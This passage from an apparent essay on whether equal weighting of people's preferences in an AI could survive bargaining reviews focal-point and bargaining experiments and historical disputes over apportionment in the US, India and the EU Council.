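Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, distinguish cues in the payoffs, such as an even split, from labels that don't affect what anyone earns. The ultimatum game shows how hard it is to tell why people choose an even split. One player proposes a division, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so proposers should offer almost nothing. In most experiments, proposers offer 40–50% on average, the most common offer is often exactly half, and responders often reject offers below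 20%. Proposers may offer half because it is the obvious division, but they may also dislike inequality, fear that a low offer will seem unkind, or follow a social norm.

The stability of equal division depends on why people choose it. Someone who likes equality may defend equal shares even when they could get more, but someone who asks for half only because they expect others to insist on half will ask for more once that expectation weakens.

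### Equal tickets or equal money

In 1975, Nydegger and Owen seated ten pairs of students at a table and asked each pair to divide a dollar. All ten pairs split it evenly. Ten other pairs divided 60 poker chips, which were worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. An equal split of the chips would have given the players 30 cents and 60 cents. All ten pairs instead gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so that each got 40 cents.

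Weight in an AI resembles the chips more than the dollar, because the same weight can be worth much more to one person than to another. When people can see this difference, they may stop seeing equal weights as equal treatment.

*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reviews that study and one the pair published in 1979. In the 1979 study, pairs of students bargained anonymously by computer over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a personal prize, and in one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. The players could divide equally by taking 50 tickets each, or by giving 75 to the player with the smaller prize and 25 to the other, so that each would win about 94 cents on average.

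When players knew only their own prizes, they divided the tickets almost evenly, with an average gap of 2.5. When they knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 35 more tickets on average. Equal money would have required a gap of 50, so the typical result was a compromise between equal tickets and equal money.

This result bears on normalisation, where one simple method is to score each person's worst outcome as 0 and their best as 1. On that scale, a player with half the tickets scores 0.5 whatever their prize, so 50 tickets each gives both players equal scores. Players accepted this division when they couldn't see the dollar amounts of the prizes, but many wanted a different one when they could.

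In their 1982 experiment, Roth and Malouf replaced the tickets with chips worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other. In some games, each chip the second player took left two fewer for the first. Players who knew only what the chips were worth to themselves still tended to take 50 each. Among players who knew both values, 37 of the 41 agreements that used all the chips fell between an equal split of chips and an equal split of money.

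Not every visible difference had this effect. In another experiment by Roth's group, described by Crawford (2013) in *Behavioural Economics*, the prizes were chips that players could later exchange for money in private. Players who knew the size of each other's chip prizes, but not what the other's chips were worth, still split the lottery tickets about evenly. Crawford infers an informal ranking in which people prefer to equalise money, equalise tickets if they lack the information to equalise money, and care least about equalising chips.

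Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then varied which players knew both prizes. One player could win $5 and the other $20, so their expected winnings were equal only if the $5 player got 80 of the 100 lottery tickets. When the $5 player didn't know the other prize, agreements clustered around 50 tickets each. When the $5 player knew both prizes, agreements moved more than halfway from there towards equal expected winnings. When only the $20 player knew both, that player usually refused to reveal the larger prize. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most of them settled for 50 tickets.

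Crawford argues that people who were only trying to be fair would not have hidden their prizes. The $20 players used an even split of tickets to protect their advantage, and the $5 players accepted it because they had no other division to point to and feared getting nothing.

Across the three experiments by Roth's group that Crawford describes, between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree. Failures were most common when both players knew enough to propose more than one kind of equality, or when they were unsure what the other knew. Two people who both want an equal division can lose the whole prize because they disagree about what to equalise. Supporters of equal votes and supporters of equally weighted preference scores might disagree in the same way.

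### Cues that favour one side

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested whether an irrelevant cue could compete with an even split. In their 1992 experiment, which Isoni and colleagues describe, two players each received four cards from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and any other combination was worth nothing. The players could pool their aces and share the money if their demands totalled no more than £10.

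Among players who held two aces, 95% demanded £5, compared with 48% of those with one ace and 52% of those with three. If demands were independent, both players would have asked for £5 in about 90% of the pairs with two aces each, but 25% of the pairs with one and three. A player with three aces needed the fourth as much as the other player needed the three, and the aces had been dealt at random. Even so, a third of the players with one ace asked for only £2.50.

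Only 12% of the players with three aces demanded £7.50, while 24% asked for a more modest £6. Still, the experiment shows that a visible difference in contributions can easily draw people away from an equal division, even when nobody did anything to earn that difference. The investors and researchers behind an AI project could point to much larger differences in contributions.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested labels directly in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. Two players each chose X or Y without communicating and earned money only if they chose the same letter. When a match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so two players picked at random would match 64% of the time. When matching on X instead paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, and matching on Y did the reverse, only 52% chose X. The expected rate of matching fell to 38%, below the 50% that would result from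 tossing coins.

When the larger payoff was $6 or $10, the expected rate of matching was 46% or 47%. Most players in these games chose the letter that paid them more. In some games with a third option, players coordinated better, especially when the conspicuous option also paid both the same. This suggests that equal payoffs can help players coordinate on a conspicuous option, and that even a ten-cent advantage for one side can make coordination harder.

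Isoni and colleagues found a less abrupt decline in 2013, using a game that looked more like bargaining. Two players saw two discs on a table, one near each player, and each secretly claimed the discs they wanted. If they both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. When the discs were worth the same, the players earned 84% of the available money on average by taking the nearer disc. They earned 65% when the values were in the ratio 6 to 5, 51% at 8 to 3, and 37% at 10 to 1. At 10 to 1, players earned almost as much (35%) when neither disc was obviously nearer to either of them.

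A later experiment tested whether unequal payoffs or conflicting preferences did more to prevent agreement. In the "pizza night" game, a couple who cannot communicate must choose the same one of two pizza restaurants. One likes pizza more and so gains more wherever they meet, but neither cares which restaurant they choose. Players agreed more often in this game than in one where each preferred a different option, even when the payoffs were as unequal as 17 and 4. The main obstacle was therefore conflict over which option to choose. Equal weighting involves this kind of conflict, because the rich and powerful would keep more influence under other rules.

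A 2019 experiment with the discs by Isoni and colleagues gives some reason to doubt Yudkowsky's view that people would agree on weights more readily before an AI had worked out what anyone wanted. Players who knew only their own values, and so didn't know whom a disc's position favoured, claimed the nearer disc less often than players who knew everyone's values. People may treat equality differently from a cue based on position, though.

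Players relied more on equality when they had 90 seconds to see and answer each other's claims. They first made sure that little money went unclaimed, then made the shares as equal as they could. They used the positions of the discs mainly to decide who got the larger share when an exactly equal split was impossible. This supports the defenders of equal weighting, who expect people to choose equality over arbitrary alternatives once they can talk.

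The procedure can also favor one of the players. In a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, two players had to coordinate on one of two outcomes, each paying 600 points to a different player and 200 to the other. They reached the first player's preferred outcome in 19% of games. That rose to 62% when that player moved before the second, even though the second couldn't see the move, and to 96% when the first player could send a message. An AI developer that announces a set of weights before anyone else might gain a similar advantage.

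The preference for equal division may also vary between countries. In 2014, Jackson and Xing gave Americans and Indians a choice of three colours, one of which paid both players equally. The equal colour was the most common choice when the researchers emphasised none of them. When they emphasised an unequal one, Indians were more likely than Americans to follow the suggestion. Emphasising the equal colour had a stronger effect on Americans.

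### What groups come to call fair

Most of these experiments record what people do on their first few attempts. In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) tested whether a division that a group had learned would last. They trained each group of students on one of four divisions, then let them bargain for 40 games.

In each game, two students claimed lottery tickets without seeing each other's claims. The roles were unequal, since a student in the strong role could get up to 10 tickets and a student in the weak role could get at most 5. If the two claims were compatible, both students got what they had claimed. Otherwise both got nothing. Each ticket gave a 1% chance of winning $10 in a draw after every ten games. The four divisions came from bargaining theory and moral philosophy:

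| Division | What it does | Strong role | Weak role | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | Gives both the same number of tickets | 4.1 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gives both the same fraction of the most they could get | 6.8 | 3.4 | 10.2 |
| Nash | Makes the product of the two gains as large as possible | 8.4 | 2.9 | 11.3 |
| Utilitarian | Makes the sum of the two gains as large as possible | 9.9 | 2.1 | 12.0 |

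People could defend several of these divisions as equal treatment. The equal-gains division gives both players the same amount, the Kalai–Smorodinsky division gives each the same fraction of their best outcome, and the utilitarian division maximizes the sum of their gains, weighted equally.

Sixteen groups of 12 students took part in the main experiment. Each student first played ten practice games against computer opponents whose claims moved gradually towards one of the four divisions. The students then played one another, with changing partners, and took each role in about half of the games. Their screens showed what everyone in the group had last claimed and how many tickets a given claim would earn on average if the others made the same claims again.

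The training worked at first, and the five groups trained on equal gains began by claiming about 4.7 tickets in the strong role and 3.8 in the weak role. By the end of the 40 games, their median claim had risen to between 6.4 and 7.2 tickets in the strong role, depending on the group, and fallen to about 3.5 in the weak role. Groups trained on the utilitarian division also moved away from it. Groups trained on the Nash division stayed close to it, and those trained on the Kalai–Smorodinsky division ended up fairly near theirs.

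Players moved away from equal gains because of how the roles limited their claims. Near an equal division, each ticket the weak player gave up made room for almost four more for the strong player. The researchers had also blurred the limit, so claims slightly over it usually succeeded. A strong player could therefore ask for a little more with little risk, but the same increase was much riskier for a weak player. As strong players raised their claims, weak players did better by lowering theirs.

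In the first real games, a student could typically gain about half a ticket, worth five cents, by changing their claim. By the last games, the possible gain had fallen to about a third of a cent. Equal gains disappeared without anyone having to vote against them or refuse to play, because students kept making small, profitable changes to their claims.

Perhaps more surprisingly, the utilitarian division broke down, even though it would have given the students the highest average earnings over the session, since everyone played both roles about equally often. It broke down because in any single game a weak player could do better by asking for slightly more.

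After the last game, the researchers asked the students what division would be fair. In each group, the median answer was close to the division the group had ended up with, even if the group had begun with equal gains. Individual answers varied much more than the medians. The researchers also asked whether people in this situation ought to "play fair" or could use whatever bargaining power they had. Of the 252 students, 89 (about 35%) said that people ought to play fair.

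Binmore and colleagues acknowledge that their display may have encouraged students to look for small gains, so they trained five more groups on equal gains and removed the part of the display that calculated average earnings. Equal gains broke down in these groups as well. How far the result extends to other games is less clear. When two people divide a fixed £10 evenly, neither can gain by changing their own demand, so small adjustments would not undermine the division in the same way. Ten practice games are also a weak substitute for a norm people have held all their lives.

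The experiment suggests that people's sense of fairness would not reliably keep weights equal if some people could repeatedly gain a little by departing from the rule. Their idea of what is fair may change as the weights do.

### Equality against a larger total

When people divide a fixed sum, splitting it equally does not reduce the total. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, studied cases where choosing an equal deal does reduce it. They had 112 people bargain in pairs over short lists of possible deals. Each pair had two minutes to exchange messages and agree on a deal, and both players got nothing if they failed. Players could not make side payments. In one set of games, they could choose an equal deal or a deal that gave one player 40 points and the other 120. Some lists let either player be the one who received 120, while others offered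 the larger share to only one of them.

| Equal deal pays each player | Pairs choosing it over two unequal deals | Pairs choosing it over one unequal deal |
|---|---|---|
| 80 points | 95% | 93% |
| 70 points | 83% | 91% |
| 60 points | 79% | 64% |
| 50 points | 46% | 32% |
| 40 points | 4% | 5% |
| 30 points | 7% | 0% |

Most pairs accepted a smaller total for the sake of equality when the equal deal paid 60 points each, or 120 in total instead of 160. Fewer than half did when it paid 50 each. Pairs almost never chose the equal deal when an unequal one would make at least one player better off and neither worse off.

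Pairs also chose the equal deal less often when the alternatives offered one player a larger gain. When the equal deal gave each player 50 points and the alternatives gave one player 40 and the other 70, 71% of pairs chose equality. When the alternatives gave 40 and 240, only 36% did, although the worse-off player would still have lost just 10 points relative to the equal deal.

These pairs' behaviour suggests that support for equal weighting would fall if it made an AI much less useful or drove away the people needed to build it. But if spreading influence widely lets people fund more of the goods they all value, as Forethought argues, they would not have to choose between equality and a larger total.

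In most of the games, the equal deal did better against two unequal deals, one favouring each player, than against one, apparently because it served as a compromise between them. In the 50-point games, 46% of pairs chose the equal deal when there were two unequal deals, compared with 32% when there was one. The commenter on Arbital's page thought that a long list of rival weightings made equal weight a poor focal point. The list may instead help equal weight if each rival favours a different party and equality lies between them. But adding a second unequal deal also made agreement harder, raising the share of pairs that failed to agree from 3% to about 8%.

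When two mirror-image deals offered a larger total than the equal one, pairs often played rock-paper-scissors in the chat to decide who would get the larger share. With payoffs of 40 and 120, this gave each player an average of 80 points, more than the certain 50 from the equal deal. The result was not binding, but the losers almost always accepted it. Pairs almost never did this when only one player could come out ahead. So people may give up equal shares but still insist on equal chances, though the losers in this experiment gave up only a few pounds.

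### Habits and group markers

People may also expect a division simply because others have used it before. The economist H. Peyton Young modelled this process in 1993, and *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) extended the model with computer simulations. Two agents meet at random, and each demands 30%, 50% or 70% of a pie. If their demands add up to more than 100%, both get nothing. Each agent records its recent opponents' demands and usually makes the demand that would have earned the most against them on average, but occasionally it makes a random demand.

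If everyone has been demanding half, demanding half is the best response, so an even split sustains itself. It can also withstand quite a few random demands. Suppose an agent's record covers its last 20 opponents. If 9 of them demanded 70% and the other 11 demanded half, asking for half would earn 50 × 11/20 = 27.5% on average. The agent would do better asking for 30%, which it is sure to get. If only 8 had demanded 70%, it would have no reason to switch.

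The researchers then labeled each agent dark or light, a visible marker that had no effect on its abilities. Agents kept separate records for dark and light opponents. In some simulations, dark agents happened to make more high demands of light ones early on. Light agents then did best by asking for 30%, which rewarded dark agents for continuing to ask for 70%. Within each group, agents still divided the pie evenly. The unequal norm between the groups developed without force, differences in ability or any original preference for one group.

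A norm that gives dark agents 70% and light agents 30% is somewhat easier to upset than an even split. If 6 of a dark agent's last 20 light opponents demanded half and the rest demanded 30%, asking for 70% would earn 70 × 14/20 = 49% on average. Asking for half would earn 50%, so the dark agent switches. It takes 9 unusual demands to move an agent away from an even split but only 6 to move one away from the 70/30 norm, which helps explain why equal division is the most stable outcome in the very long run.

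However, reaching equal division can take a very long time. Even without markers, a population can get stuck with agents demanding either 70% or 30% and often failing to agree. In one such simulation, agents received only about a quarter of the pie on average. With just ten agents, a record of 13 opponents and a 10% rate of random demands, it took more than 100,000 rounds on average to reach equality. Populations escaped unequal norms between groups so rarely that the researchers didn't try to measure how long it took. They note that human societies don't have time for a million interactions per person.

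In one simulation, dark agents shared equally with one another and dominated the light agents, who were in constant conflict among themselves. This pattern could last for a very long time even though every agent was responding sensibly to its own experience.

Real markers can affect people in a similar way. In Holm's experiments in Sweden, both men and women insisted on their own preferred outcome more often when they believed the other player was a woman. People bargaining over how much weight an AI gives each person would know one another's nationality and wealth, and bring expectations about who usually gives way. The simulations suggest that equal weights could last if people adopted them early, but so could unequal weights.

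### Small prizes and two players

In most of these experiments, the players got nothing if they failed to agree. This sets the left side of the walk-away condition, *p*(1 − *c*) ≤ 1/*n*, to zero, so any equal share is better than refusing. Governments and AI companies would have much better outside options. However, *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game* (Bolton and Karagözoğlu, 2016) cites experiments by Anbarcı and Feltovich in which changing what players received after failing to agree affected their agreements much less than standard theory implies.

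Bolton and Karagözoğlu studied bargaining between players with unequal power. Some players could end the talks at any time with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. These players had also done better on a quiz, and could point to a precedent for giving the better performer 75%. Having the final offer helped them, but most agreements still gave them between 50% and 75%. The other player could reject the offer and leave both with nothing, a threat that a party able to build a powerful AI alone would not face.

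The prizes were also small. In the experiment by Parravano and Poulsen (2015), larger payoffs made players more likely to coordinate on a conspicuous label when their interests coincided, but made no difference when each player preferred a different outcome. The largest payoffs were only 30 times the smallest. People willing to give up £2 to avoid an argument may not be willing to give up most of their country's influence, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would behave if control of the future were at stake.

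Two-player games also rule out the coalitions that can upset equal shares in larger groups. When two people divide a prize, either can block a deal, so neither can be outvoted. The simulated populations were larger, but their members met in pairs and could not form coalitions.

Large groups would have to bargain through representatives, which might make a focal point easier to find. Sitzia and Zheng had teams of two play some of the games with discs and labels, and the teams chose the conspicuous option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs differed only slightly. But representatives have to decide whether to give equal weight to each delegation or to each person represented. If one delegation represents a million people and another a billion, weighting the delegations equally gives each person in the smaller group a thousand times as much influence as each person in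 the larger one.

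## Weighting by population and the claim of equal states

Equal votes for delegations and equal weight for persons can both be defended as fair, but they are equivalent only if every delegation represents the same number of people. That almost never happens, so negotiators have to choose between the two kinds of equality. Americans, Indians and Europeans have all argued over this choice, with very different results.

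### One vote for each colony

In September 1774, delegates from twelve of Britain's American colonies met in Philadelphia as the First Continental Congress to organise resistance to the British government. On the first day, James Duane of New York asked how they would vote. *Diary of John Adams, volume 2* lists the three methods he mentioned: one vote per colony, one per delegate, or votes according to each colony's "interests", meaning its importance.

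Patrick Henry of Virginia, the most populous colony, thought it a great injustice for a little colony to have the same weight as a great one. John Sullivan of New Hampshire answered that small colonies had just as much to lose, since each also had "its All at Stake". A colony of 50,000 people would lose everything if it lost its liberties, just as a colony of 500,000 would, but ten times as many people would lose everything in the larger colony.

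Adams, who represented Massachusetts, saw problems with all three methods. With one vote per colony, five small colonies of 100,000 people each could outvote four large ones of 500,000 each, so half a million people could overrule two million. One vote per delegate would favor colonies that had sent more than their share of delegates. Weighting votes by importance was difficult because nobody could agree whether to measure it by inhabitants, trade or a mixture of the two. Adams doubted that anyone could establish even the number of inhabitants, and he didn't think the colonies should rely on one another's estimates.

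The next day, Henry declared that government was dissolved, that the old distinctions between colonies had gone with it, and that he was "not a Virginian, but an American". He said he would be satisfied if representation followed the number of free people, with slaves not counted at all. Thomas Lynch of South Carolina wanted representation based on both population and property. Samuel Ward of Rhode Island pointed out that Virginia's counties each sent two members to its assembly despite differing greatly in wealth and population. Congress gave each colony one vote and recorded that it did so because it could not at present "procure proper materials for ascertaining the importance of each Colony".

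Population weighting therefore lost partly because there was no census, much as Roth and Malouf's players split lottery tickets evenly when they couldn't see each other's prizes. But the American rule of equal votes for states lasted long after census figures became available.

In 1777, Congress drew up the Articles of Confederation, the union's first constitution, which again gave each state one vote and required every state legislature to approve any amendment. According to *Records of the Federal Convention*, Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts later said that he had supported equal votes against his own judgement, "under the pressure of public danger, and the obstinacy of the lesser States". In a later debate recorded there, Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania complained that the small states had "extorted" equality when the large ones needed them against Britain.

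### The convention of 1787

By 1787, Congress could neither collect taxes nor enforce its decisions, and delegates met in Philadelphia to design a stronger government. Virginia's delegates wanted each state's seats in both houses of a new legislature to depend on its population or wealth, instead of every state having the same number.

Before they could debate this, the delegates had to decide how the convention itself would vote. *Madison's Notes* (1911), the record kept by James Madison of Virginia, describes a plan by Gouverneur Morris and others from Pennsylvania for the large states to refuse the small ones an equal vote from the start. The Virginians stopped it because they feared a split and thought the small states would be easier to persuade later, when those states could see what an effective government would offer them in return.

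As a result, each state had one vote on whether to keep equal voting. This was close to Barberà and Jackson's test for self-stability, in which a rule must survive a vote held under that rule.

In a speech recorded in *Debate on State Equality in the Senate*, James Wilson of Pennsylvania asked whether the new government was for men "or for the imaginary beings called States". He calculated that seven of the thirteen states, with 24 ninetieths of the people (about 27%), could outvote the other six. Alexander Hamilton of New York called the dispute "a contest for power, not for liberty". He argued that Delaware, with 40,000 people, would lose power if it had a tenth of the votes of Pennsylvania, which had 400,000, but that its people would be no less free, because each of them would count as much as each Pennsylvanian.

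Roger Sherman of Connecticut defended equal votes for states with an argument usually made for equal votes for persons. He said that a rich man who joins a society gives up more than a poor man does, but is equally safe with an equal vote. If the rich man had votes in proportion to his wealth, the poor man's rights would no longer be secure. Madison reports this speech in *Records of the Federal Convention* alongside his own view that sovereigns can deal as equals only when making treaties. France, England and Spain might sign a trade agreement with Monaco on equal terms, but they would not give it an equal vote in a council that could tax them and raise armies unless they expected to control the council by force.

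Sherman's comparison also treats a state as if it were one person. A rich man with one vote has the same say as anyone else, but when each state has one vote, a Virginian has much less say than a Delawarean. Two delegates from New Jersey, a small state, conceded that equal votes were unjust between states of such different sizes, and suggested redrawing the borders to make the states equal. This would have given both states and individuals an equal say, but neither large nor small states were ready to have their borders redrawn.

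The delegates also argued about who would suffer most if the talks failed. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts thought that without a union Delaware would be at the mercy of Pennsylvania, so the weak states had the most to gain from one. Luther Martin of Maryland replied that the large states were weak for their size and that if three of them formed a league, the other ten could do the same. Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned that the small states would let foreign powers take them "by the hand" before they let themselves be ruined. Hamilton also thought a break-up would lead to foreign alliances, which would drag all the states into Europe's quarrels.

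Each side was estimating how the states would fare if the union broke up. If Gorham was right that the small states would fare badly, they should have accepted weighting by population. But the large states also stood to lose from a break-up, and the small ones seemed more willing to risk it.

The delegates voted on equal state votes four times in less than three weeks:

| Date in 1787 | What a vote in favour would do | States for | States against | Divided |
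|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 June | Keep equal state votes in the first house | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 July | Give states equal votes in the second house | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 July | Keep equal votes for the second house in a committee's compromise | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 July | Adopt the whole compromise | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Population weighting won the vote for the first house on 29 June partly because some states voted based on the size they hoped to reach. Georgia was one of the smallest states, but it sided with Virginia and Pennsylvania. Bedford said it had "an eye to her future wealth and greatness".

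Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut then proposed equal votes in the second house, which would protect the small states as the first house protected the large ones. Madison objected that a minority with a veto can do more than protect itself, because it can refuse to pass necessary laws until the majority makes concessions. He had once seen one member of Congress, whose state had only two delegates present, hold up six states for three days until they gave him what he wanted.

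After the tie on 2 July, a committee with one member from each state recommended Ellsworth's plan. As a concession to the large states, only the first house could originate money bills. Gerry disliked equal votes but preferred them to no agreement. He thought a flawed government that the states accepted would work better than a proper one imposed on discontented states.

That attitude decided the final vote. If Massachusetts, a large state, had voted against the compromise on 16 July, the vote would have tied again. But Gerry and Caleb Strong voted for it, which split their delegation and cancelled its vote. By the census of 1790, the five states in favour had about 1.2 million people and the four against had about 1.5 million, so the compromise would have failed if the states' votes had been weighted by population. The next morning, delegates from the large states met to discuss resisting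 it but could not agree on a plan.

### The three-fifths clause and the permanent Senate

The House of Representatives also departed from a simple headcount. Under the three-fifths clause, a state's seats depended on its free population plus three-fifths of the people enslaved there. Congress had originally proposed the ratio in 1783 for dividing taxes among the states.

Enslaved people could not vote, so counting them increased the weight of the free people around them. In 1790, Virginia had about 455,000 free and 293,000 enslaved inhabitants. When seats were allocated, it counted as roughly 631,000 people, which gave each free Virginian the weight of 1.39 free people in a state without slavery. In 1774, Henry had been willing to leave slaves out of the count altogether. A rule that follows population can still be far from weighting persons equally if it counts people who have no say in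 choosing the representatives.

Madison thought the real division was between the North and the South, not between large and small states, and that it came mainly from slavery. He considered giving each side an advantage in one house by counting only free people for one house and everyone, including slaves, for the other. He held back partly because he didn't want to stir up a conflict that already arose too easily.

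Later events supported his view of the division. Because every state had two senators, the balance in the Senate between slave and free states depended on how many of each there were. In 1820, Congress preserved that balance by admitting Maine as a free state and clearing the way for Missouri to join as a slave state, which it did in 1821. When each state has an equal vote, factions have a reason to create states, much as people might copy minds to gain votes if an AI gave every mind equal weight.

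The Civil War ended slavery, and the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 removed the three-fifths ratio. Equal votes in the Senate had much stronger protection. Shortly before the convention ended in September 1787, the small states worried that later amendments would take away what they had won. Gouverneur Morris, who had complained of extortion in July, proposed that no state could lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent, and nobody opposed him.

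This is stronger in one respect than the unanimity requirement in Barberà and Jackson's model, because the state that stands to lose can block a change even if every other state agrees. Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware in 1790. By the 2020 census, California had more than 68 times as many as Wyoming, and each still had two senators. Many people would like to replace the arrangement, but it has lasted because they have almost no lawful way to do so.

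### Equal districts in the 1960s

Within the states, population weighting eventually prevailed almost completely. Many state legislatures had gone decades without redrawing their districts, while millions of people moved from farms to cities. Tennessee had not reapportioned its legislature since 1901, although its constitution required it to do so every ten years. The legislators who could have corrected this owed their seats to the old map, so they had an incentive to keep the unequal weights.

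In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the United States Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could hear complaints about unequal districts. Two years later, in *Wesberry v. Sanders*, it required each state to make its congressional districts as equal in population as practicable. The case came from Georgia, where the district around Atlanta had 823,680 people and another had 272,154. A vote in the smaller district counted about three times as much.

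*Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) extended the principle to both houses of state legislatures, with Chief Justice Earl Warren writing that "legislators represent people, not trees or acres". In Alabama, areas with about a quarter of the population could elect a majority in either house, and the largest state senate district had about 41 times as many people as the smallest. Alabama's defenders pointed to the United States Senate and argued that if Wyoming could have as many senators as California, a rural county could have as many as a city. Warren replied that the states were sovereign when they bargained over the terms of the union, whereas counties had never been sovereign.

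The distinction rests partly on bargaining power. Delaware could have refused to join the union in 1787, but a county in Alabama could make no comparable threat. Warren's principle also does not explain why a bargain between states should bind people born long afterwards.

In a companion case, *Lucas v. Forty-Fourth General Assembly of Colorado*, the Court went further and struck down a plan that voters had approved. Colorado's voters had chosen, by a large majority and in every county, to apportion one house strictly by population and give sparsely settled areas extra seats in the other. The Court held that a majority could not vote away an individual's right to an equally weighted vote. Judges protected equal weighting from a popular decision here, which counts against the view that it would survive on its own popularity.

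Opponents tried to reverse the rulings by amending the Constitution. Senator Everett Dirksen proposed an amendment that would let states apportion one house on a basis other than population. It won majorities in the Senate in 1965 and 1966 but not the necessary two-thirds. A campaign for a constitutional convention fell one or two states short of the number it needed. By then, states were holding elections under the new maps, and the city and suburban legislators who had gained seats had a strong interest in keeping them. The difficulty of amending the Constitution, which helps preserve unequal representation in the Senate, now also protected equal districts.

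### India's frozen seats

By default, India's constitution requires seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, to be divided among the states in proportion to population and readjusted after each census. This readjustment is called delimitation.

In 1976, Parliament froze each state's share of seats based on the 1971 census. National policy was to slow population growth everywhere, but growth was slowing faster in some states than in others. Reallocating seats by current population would have moved them from states that followed the policy to states that did not. The freeze was due to last until after the 2001 census, but in 2001 Parliament extended it until the first census after 2026. *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different* (Patel, 2026) describes a conflict between equal weight for every citizen's vote and fairness to states that slowed their growth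 and pay more into national revenues.

By the 2011 census, Kerala in the south had one seat for every 1.67 million people and Rajasthan in the north had one for every 2.74 million, so a Keralan had about 1.6 times the weight of a Rajasthani. This gap is much smaller than the one between Wyoming and California, but it affects the house that chooses the government.

In April 2026, the government proposed allocating seats by population again, using the 2011 census. The bill would have raised the maximum size of the Lok Sabha to 850 and allowed a third of the seats to be reserved for women in time for the 2029 election. It failed despite a vote of 298 to 230 in favor, because a constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of those voting, or 352 votes.

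The government returned in late November with a different bill, which would raise every state's seats by half, round up the fractions, and freeze the states' shares until 2051. The table compares this with allocating seats by population in a house of about the same size. The population-based figures come from Surya and Sriram's *Issues for Consideration* (2026), written for the research institute PRS, and the others from Tiwari's *Hindi Belt Loses Out as Delimitation Bill Sidesteps "One Person, One Vote"*.

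| State | Seats now | Larger house, by 2011 headcount | Larger house, under the December bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 133 | 120 |
| Bihar | 40 | 69 | 60 |
| Rajasthan | 25 | 46 | 38 |
| Tamil Nadu | 39 | 48 | 59 |
| Kerala | 20 | 22 | 30 |

Tamil Nadu would have gained nine seats even if seats had been allocated by headcount, but its share of the house would have fallen from 7.2% to 5.9%. It would still have lost power, because a state's ability to win votes in Parliament depends on its share of the seats.

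The guarantee of equal increases won over eight southern regional parties, including the DMK, which had argued that a headcount would punish southern states for controlling their populations. On 1 December, the Lok Sabha passed the bill by 363 votes to 166. Two days later the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, passed it by 177 to 65, as The New Indian Express reported in *With Rajya Sabha nod, Parliament passes Delimitation Bill linked to women's reservation* (2026).

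The bill will become part of the constitution only if at least 14 of India's 28 state legislatures ratify it and the president then assents. The states have no deadline (IANS, *Rajya Sabha asks states to ratify constitution 132nd Amendment Bill 2026*, 2026). By 7 December, five had ratified it: Bihar, Assam, Manipur, Madhya Pradesh and Andhra Pradesh (The Indian Awaaz, *Assemblies of Bihar, Assam, Manipur, MP, Andhra ratify legislation*, 2026). After the president's assent, the extra seats take effect only once a Delimitation Commission has redrawn the constituencies (Bar & Bench, *Constitution (132nd Amendment) Bill*, 2026).

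India is deciding whether to postpone equal weight for persons through a ratification vote in which each state legislature counts once, however many people it represents. The 14 smallest states, with about 12% of India's population, could in principle ratify the amendment without any of the others.

Bihar's early ratification suggests that not every group defends its own weight. The bill gives Bihar nine fewer seats than the headcount allocation in the table, though still 20 more than it has now. The Hitavada reported in *States set to ratify women’s quota, delimitation bills* (2026) that Bihar's chief minister welcomed the bill as a step towards empowering women. Legislators vote on a whole package, and they may be loyal to a party as well as to a state.

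### The Council of the European Union

Governments in the European Union have used several compromises between equal states and equal persons. The Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, shares the power to pass EU laws with an elected parliament. Under the Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, Germany had 29 votes in the Council, the same as France, Italy and Britain, though it had about 20 million more people than any of them. Poland had 27 votes with less than half of Germany's population, and Malta had 3.

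In the early 2000s, European governments drafted a treaty that would replace these votes with a test of population and a test of the number of states. Poland stood to lose more than almost any other member. In 2007, its government proposed giving each state votes in proportion to the square root of its population. The table uses populations from that year and sets Germany's weight at 100.

| Rule | Germany | Poland | Malta |
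|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Treaty of Nice | 100 | 93 | 10 |
| Square root of population | 100 | 68 | 7 |
| Population | 100 | 46 | 0.5 |

The square root rule was worse for Poland than the Treaty of Nice and much better than weighting by population. Poland's prime minister, Jarosław Kaczyński, also argued that his country would have had 66 million people if it had not lived through the Second World War. His argument shifted the disagreement from whether to count people to whether to include those who would have existed.

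Poland had a veto, because every member has to agree to a new treaty, but Poland found little support beyond the Czech government. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor and chair of the summit, threatened to start work on the treaty without Poland. Poland gave up square-root voting in exchange for a delay. The new rule began in 2014, and until 2017 any member could ask the Council to use the Nice votes instead.

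Under the rule, which became part of the Treaty of Lisbon, most proposals need the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. With 27 members, this means at least 15 states. It takes at least four states to block a proposal on population grounds, so three large countries cannot do it alone. As in the American Congress, a proposal has to satisfy both equality between states and equality between people, but here a single chamber applies both tests.

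### Penrose's square root

Poland's proposal served its interests, but it relied on a 60-year-old argument that had nothing to do with Poland. In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose studied what is now called two-tier voting, in which people vote within groups such as states and the groups' delegates then cast weighted votes. He asked how to give every person the same chance of changing the final result.

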